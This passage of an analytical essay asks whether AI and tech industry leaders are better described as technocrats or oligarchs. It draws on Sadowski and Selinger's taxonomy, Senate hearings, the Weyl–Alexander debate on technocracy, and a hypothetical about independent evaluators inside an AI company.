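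Neither result is strong evidence. The list of merit words includes "great", one of the two words the tech elite used most, so cheerful publicity would score highly. The list of democracy words includes "conference", so an invitation to a software conference would count as mentioning democracy. The correlation between money and democracy was close to zero for both the elite (0.01) and everyone else (0.05), but two things can each be linked to a third without being linked to each other.

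The researchers also examined the mission statements of 60 foundations that people on the list had set up. Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most frequent words, although the foundations' main concerns were education and research. This fits the idea of private people taking over public problems, but it is weak evidence because charities mostly describe their own work.

### Who believes that AI is inevitable?

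A more recent study bears on the claim of inevitability. For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the texts promised a better, almost utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Sadowski and Selinger would have expected this, but the study used one code for both "main" and "inevitable", so the count doesn't show how many texts claimed inevitability.

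He also found that the authors disagreed widely. The investor Marc Andreessen called the precautionary principle an enemy; that principle holds that society should guard against serious harms before they are fully proven. According to Fortune (2026), Andreessen's manifesto presents free-market "techno-capitalism" as able to solve every problem, which makes him both a solutionist and a libertarian. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, by contrast, wanted legal and political mechanisms to keep AI under society's control, which a technocrat who thought technique should replace politics would be unlikely to request.

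*What Does the AI Elite Think* (2026) reports strong technological determinism among groups drawn from 100 influential people in AI. However, it used a language model to extract coherent belief systems from their statements and actions, and a model given that task may well make their beliefs look more coherent than they are.

Determinism matters more if legislators share it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, and argues that senators took up the industry's belief that AI is inevitable. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chip company Nvidia both used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle, but Booker can't have got it from Dally, because Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, is a better example. He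 knew that some experts wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." But he also compared AI to a gold rush, which suggests that he was thinking of competition between people rather than a logic within the technology.

Leach also observes that the industry called AI unstoppable yet too fragile to survive much regulation. These claims could be consistent if a witness meant that AI will advance somewhere in the world, but that strict rules would drive it out of the United States. In that case, Congress still has a choice about what happens in its own country, and AI's inevitability elsewhere doesn't settle what Congress should do.

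### Belief and power

A billionaire who says he wants to cure disease may believe it, may say it to attract recruits, or may be repeating what his publicist wrote. Nachtwey and Seidl think most tech elites are sincere, but add that most companies chose profit when it conflicted with their principles. Sincerity affects the classification if technocracy is a form of paternalism, but the taxi driver loses the same influence whether or not the elites are sincere.

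Leaders' solutionist beliefs also do not show that they get their way. Google took a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to use AI to improve the targeting of drone strikes. The contract drew protests from employees who had believed the company's talk of doing good, and Google decided not to renew it. In this case, the solutionist ideas that helped Google's leaders motivate their staff also limited what those leaders could do.

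Technology companies can also exercise great power without acting as technocrats. In 2012, Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked visitors to their sites to contact Congress about a bill that would have made them liable for content that infringed copyright. So many people did that support for the bill collapsed. The companies won by mobilising voters rather than by claiming that experts should decide.

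Some technology leaders have since moved closer to government. *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2026), a report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes a small network of them in the United States who have gone from lobbying the government to embedding themselves in it. Clingendael names Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman among those with direct influence in government, and says that such executives promote both deregulation and "data-driven governance." Deregulation fits the libertarian reading, while data-driven governance fits the technocratic one. An executive who takes a government post can no longer answer critics by saying that he holds no public office. But "influence" can mean anything from drafting a rule to being able to call the president, and only a record of particular decisions would show which kind these executives had.

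## How has the critique been carried over to AI leaders?

Critics have accused AI leaders of technocracy much more often than they have applied the taxonomy to them. Sadowski cited the 2014 article when he returned to the subject in 2020, and Jańczuk cited it in her article on AI, but neither sorted AI leaders by domain, means and harm. Other writers reached similar conclusions without using the article.

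### More consultation, or a contest over power

In 2020 Sadowski criticised how governments make decisions about new technologies such as genetically modified food. Officials estimate how likely a harm is and what it would cost, but these estimates don't address the questions he noted the public tends to ask: whether it can trust the institutions in charge, who will pay if something goes wrong, and whether anyone respected its right to refuse.

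The usual remedy for technocracy is to involve the public, for example through citizens' panels. Sadowski supported this but didn't think it was enough on its own, because it assumes that a better procedure would fix the problem, which he considered a technocratic idea in itself. Experts who believe their methods have already found the answer have no reason to listen to a panel, however well it is run. He therefore wanted researchers to study technocrats as well as citizens, and to confront the technocrats' power directly. His examples of technocrats included the entrepreneurs, executives and engineers of Silicon Valley.

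Jańczuk takes her picture of a technocratic society from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which managers and engineers live on one side of a river, almost everyone else lives on the other, and machines have gradually taken over production and political decisions. One of her suggestions for combining expertise with democracy is the consensus conference, at which citizens question experts. The Danish Board of Technology held 19 of these in the 1980s and 1990s, on subjects such as food irradiation and genetic engineering. She thinks such meetings could help to reduce social divisions, but admits that they would do little to stop people from coming to see themselves as machines in need of an upgrade, an idea she finds in Elon Musk's plan to protect humanity from AI with brain implants.

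Sadowski's doubts seem justified in the case of AI companies. A government that organises a panel has at least agreed to hear it, but OpenAI could train a larger model even if a panel advised against it. Still, people who want to confront a company's power also need a procedure, such as an election, a strike or a lawsuit, and some of these work better than others. His argument counts against relying on consultation alone, but it doesn't show that methods are unimportant.

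### Sadowski's turn to capital

By 2025 Sadowski was explaining the industry mainly by who owns it. The University of California Press page for his second book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, describes technology and capitalism as two systems that people treat as "above and beyond us." The title refers to a mechanic, who knows how a machine works, and a Luddite, who knows whose purposes it serves.

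Sadowski discussed the book in an interview on the eve of Donald Trump's second inauguration, published as *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (Hendrix, 2025). He called technology companies "apex capitalists" that will act as capitalists have for 300 years. In his view, investors hope AI will be a "perpetual value machine" that would create endless profit without workers who want wages and time off. He said Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had dropped a mask rather than recently changed their politics, and that their closeness to Trump was the latest stage of a long partnership between capital and the state.

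This diagnosis differs from the one in Sadowski's earlier work, which defined technocracy by the authority it gives to technical expertise. If executives behave as any capitalist would, it hardly matters whether they believe that every problem has an engineering solution. Expertise still has a role in his account, though. Forelle (2026), in *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, reports that Sadowski's chapter on finance and insurance describes how machine learning makes biased assessments of risk look neutral. That resembles his 2020 complaint, except that other people now profit from the experts' numbers.

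The new account explains some things well, such as why companies collect data they have no plans to use. It is less helpful in explaining why executives with similar incentives disagree about regulation. Forelle, who likes the book, criticises it for broad generalisations and for following Marxist theory closely without considering its weaknesses. Sadowski also said in the interview that there was nowhere near enough consumer demand to justify the investment in AI. That claim looks weaker now that more than a billion people use AI, although this alone doesn't show that the spending will pay off.

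Red Pepper, a British left-wing magazine, found the book vague about what to do. Sadowski was more specific in the interview, where he suggested that workers refuse tools like Microsoft's Copilot and explain to their bosses why the tools make the work worse. He also praised Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Joe Biden and made companies delete algorithms they had built on illegally acquired data. But many of the scholars van Bentum reviews would call the FTC technocratic, because it is run by appointed officials with specialist knowledge. Sadowski apparently doesn't object to experts using power against capital.

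### Selinger and the predictable person

Selinger has stayed closer to what the taxonomy calls existential harm. Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, compare people with "simple machines", which follow a program and are fully predictable. They argue that if people consistently behave like such machines, we may need to examine the technology around them. They call technology that makes people this predictable "engineered determinism", and say that people in a world governed by it would "perform rather than live their lives." They want everyone to be free to switch off and free from having their conduct engineered.

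Frischmann and Selinger's argument depends on pluralism, the view that people can reasonably hold different ideas of a good life. A company that arranged everyone's day for maximum convenience would impose one such idea through its designs, even if every customer was happy, and later generations would grow up with the result. The objection would hold whether the company's leaders were experts or merely rich. Predictability is only a rough sign of harm, though, since drivers who always stop at red lights are predictable and better off for it. Frischmann and Selinger treat machine-like behaviour as a reason to look more closely, so someone still has to judge each case.

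Selinger's recent public work seems to be more about using AI than about the people who run AI companies. His university, RIT, lists a January 2026 Boston Globe essay, "Don't take advice from AI. Use it to brainstorm instead," and a 2025 Washington Post interview about how to avoid trusting AI blindly.

### "Authoritarian technocracy"

LaFrance (2024) makes the best-known charge that AI leaders are technocrats in *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, an essay for The Atlantic that doesn't mention Sadowski and Selinger. She says that the industry has a coherent ideology of "authoritarian technocracy." She argues that many of its leaders believe technological progress is always good and nobody should constrain their power, and that they impose these beliefs, through the systems they build, on people they haven't consulted.

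LaFrance thinks the companies could not behave this way without a philosophy of inevitability, which she defines as the idea that if you can build something new, you must. Her examples support a slightly different claim. Zuckerberg once said that if Facebook hadn't built a huge social network, someone else would have, which is a prediction about competitors rather than a claim that Facebook had a duty to build one. Sam Altman of OpenAI told one of her colleagues that in a well-functioning world, building artificial general intelligence "should be a project of governments." LaFrance objects that he kept building it, which is a fair criticism, but his remark doesn't sound like the view of someone who thinks experts should replace governments.

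Andreessen, whose manifesto LaFrance discusses at length, is an even odder example of a technocrat. He names the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" as an enemy and calls it unelected and unaccountable. LaFrance replies that this description fits him and his peers. He is unelected, but his power comes from investing, and he shows no sign of wanting experts to run society.

The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, by Anton Cebalo, directly links Howard Scott to today's technology leaders. Cebalo thinks they share Scott's belief that every social process is measurable, so someone with enough data can predict and direct society. But they want to save capitalism, which Scott wanted to abolish, and they don't need a mass movement because they already own so much.

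The people he describes have very different plans. Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, wants to merge the technology industry with the state. The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants technologists to leave the state and settle their own territories, where loyal citizens would wear grey, as Scott's followers did. A faith in measurement could lead to either plan, so it can't explain why someone chose one over the other.

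### Weyl, Alexander and AI alignment

Glen Weyl criticises technocracy as an insider. He is an economist who designs auctions and other social mechanisms, and he grew up in Silicon Valley as the child of technology executives. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should handle most of government. In its milder versions, the public judges only the final results. He objects that every formal model leaves something out, and that the people who would notice are often outside the group that built it. He wants designers to make their systems "legible", or clear enough for outsiders to criticise, even with some loss of efficiency.

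Weyl names AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one of several technocratic projects. He compares it to a "genius dictator alignment problem", asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public when a democrat would refuse to have the dictator. He therefore wants institutions that prevent any small group, or any machine, from holding so much power. He also thinks that a narrow community can't specify what is good for everyone, which would make alignment impossible on its own terms.

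The comparison works only if alignment is meant to produce one dominant machine with the right values. If thousands of clinics and shops each used a modest AI system, and none dominated, they would still want those systems to do what they asked and avoid harming anyone. Developers also don't have to define the good for everyone if they can build systems that follow instructions and accept correction. Someone would still have to decide whose instructions come first. AI companies now largely decide this themselves, which gives Weyl a good reason to want stronger institutions.

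The blogger Scott Alexander belongs to the "rationalist" community that Weyl had criticised. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, he argued that the word runs together at least five questions:

- whether someone plans a system or lets it evolve
- whether fixed rules or human judgement make the decisions
- how democratic the government is
- how far expert opinion outweighs popular opinion
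- whether planners consult the people affected

Brasília, the planned capital that Weyl calls a monument to technocratic arrogance, scores badly on several of these. But nobody tested its design in a trial first, so its failure is weak evidence about tested policies.

Alexander mainly defended fixed rules, because they restrain biased officials. A short formula for drawing electoral districts can favour a party only slightly, and anyone can inspect it. He skipped Weyl's passage on AI, which he thought was so much worse than the rest that ignoring it was kinder, so the two never argued about alignment. His defence of rules doesn't help AI leaders much, because they don't release models according to a public formula, and a large neural network is as hard to inspect as the machine in Sætra's AI technocracy.

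In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he didn't know the rationalists' views well. He said he had nothing against fixed rules if their designers could justify them to people who think differently. He also objected to Alexander citing school desegregation as a technocratic success, since activists had fought for it for decades before the Supreme Court ordered it.

### Technocrats or oligarchs?

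In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex and, in a passage LaFrance quotes, that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. Biden recalled the first warning in his own farewell address in January 2025, which Hendrix quotes. He spoke of a "tech-industrial complex" and said that an oligarchy, or rule by a few usually rich people, was taking shape in America. If Biden was right, "technocrat" is too kind a word for AI leaders, because it suggests that their power comes from their knowledge.

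There is good evidence for the less flattering word, "oligarchy". In September 2025 Trump gave a dinner for more than two dozen technology leaders and officials. According to The Brooklyn Rail, Zuckerberg promised to invest 600 billion dollars, and a microphone then caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Someone attending as an expert would presumably have had his own figure. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that the people who fund and develop AI work through networks of power and wealth and try to sustain them. Cebalo also cites the political scientist Sheri Berman, who observed that few people will argue for oligarchy when the public is angry, and that rule by unelected experts is a less offensive substitute.

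Money and expertise both mattered when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in late 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire him and anyone from OpenAI who wanted to follow, and he soon got his job back. Microsoft could make the offer because it had the money, but the offer threatened OpenAI only because the researchers who might leave were hard to replace. Their expertise gave them a great deal of power without putting them in charge.

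The taxonomy fits this badly because its means are mandates, nudges and technological design. It has no category for money, such as an investment, or for a dinner with the president.

The choice between "oligarchy" and "technocracy" also affects the remedy. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies that produce AI as a public good, with research organised like the national laboratories. That would take the companies away from their owners, but it would also give appointed experts control of a powerful technology, as Smyth hoped to do with his National Council of Scientists. The country might replace an oligarchy with a technocracy unless Congress understood the work well enough to oversee it.

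Some AI leaders may have power as the president's allies, but this power seems less secure than power from ownership. Musk joined the government and left abruptly without making the cuts he had promised. In December 2025, Trump issued an order to stop states from regulating AI. But by March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, he was embracing some regulation as discontent with the "tech oligarchs" grew before the midterm elections.

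On balance, "oligarchy" is a better word than "technocracy" for how AI leaders get and keep their power. "Technocracy" still describes part of how they use that power, for example when a company's staff decide how a model will answer millions of people and treat this as an engineering problem.

### What AI leaders say for themselves

AI leaders don't usually claim a right to rule. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). A classic technocrat would have said that the people in charge were there because they knew best.

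They also warn the public about their own products. In January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word essay saying that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026). This was a considerable change from 2016, when he helped define AI safety as a set of problems with the machine, leaving politics aside. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Altman comparing the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagining scientists who look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" Both men had signed a 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority."

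If these statements are sincere, they count against LaFrance's claim that such people want unconstrained power. But a warning can also be a claim to expertise, since whoever best understands a danger seems the obvious person to consult. The phrase "by accident" also leaves out the founders' decisions to start their companies and raise billions of dollars, though luck may explain which companies grew fastest. Leaders also give up little by asking for outside control until someone actually gets it, so the terms on which a company lets outsiders in are more informative than the request.

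### An exercise: evaluators inside an AI company

Suppose an AI company invites outside evaluators to work inside it, though no law requires it to. They may publish their findings, and the company can't veto a report but can redact passages it considers confidential. Sadowski and Selinger wrote in 2014, so applying their categories to such an arrangement is only an exercise.

The domain is private industry, and the evaluators can use none of the means in the taxonomy. They can say publicly that the company is wrong, but they can't make it change anything. The closest thing to a mandate is the company's right to redact, which the evaluators have to accept.

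Whether this does political harm depends on what it is compared with. The public knows more than it would with no evaluators, because evaluators can check the company's account of its risks against what they see inside. However, the public doesn't choose the evaluators or see everything they see. If the evaluators report that a new model is safe to release, the company might remove some of their evidence on the grounds that it would help competitors. The company may be right about that, but readers can't check without the missing evidence.

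The evaluators are more likely to cause discursive harm than existential harm, because they study models and the company that makes them, not the public. If legislators and journalists discuss only what the evaluators measure, they may debate how fast AI is improving without asking whether people want it to improve that fast. The reports may help the public decide whether to trust a company, but they can't settle the other questions Sadowski raised in 2020, about who pays for harm and who consented.

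The company can also end the arrangement whenever it wants. A law could instead require AI companies to admit evaluators who work for a public authority. These evaluators would still be experts, but their mandate would come from elected legislators.
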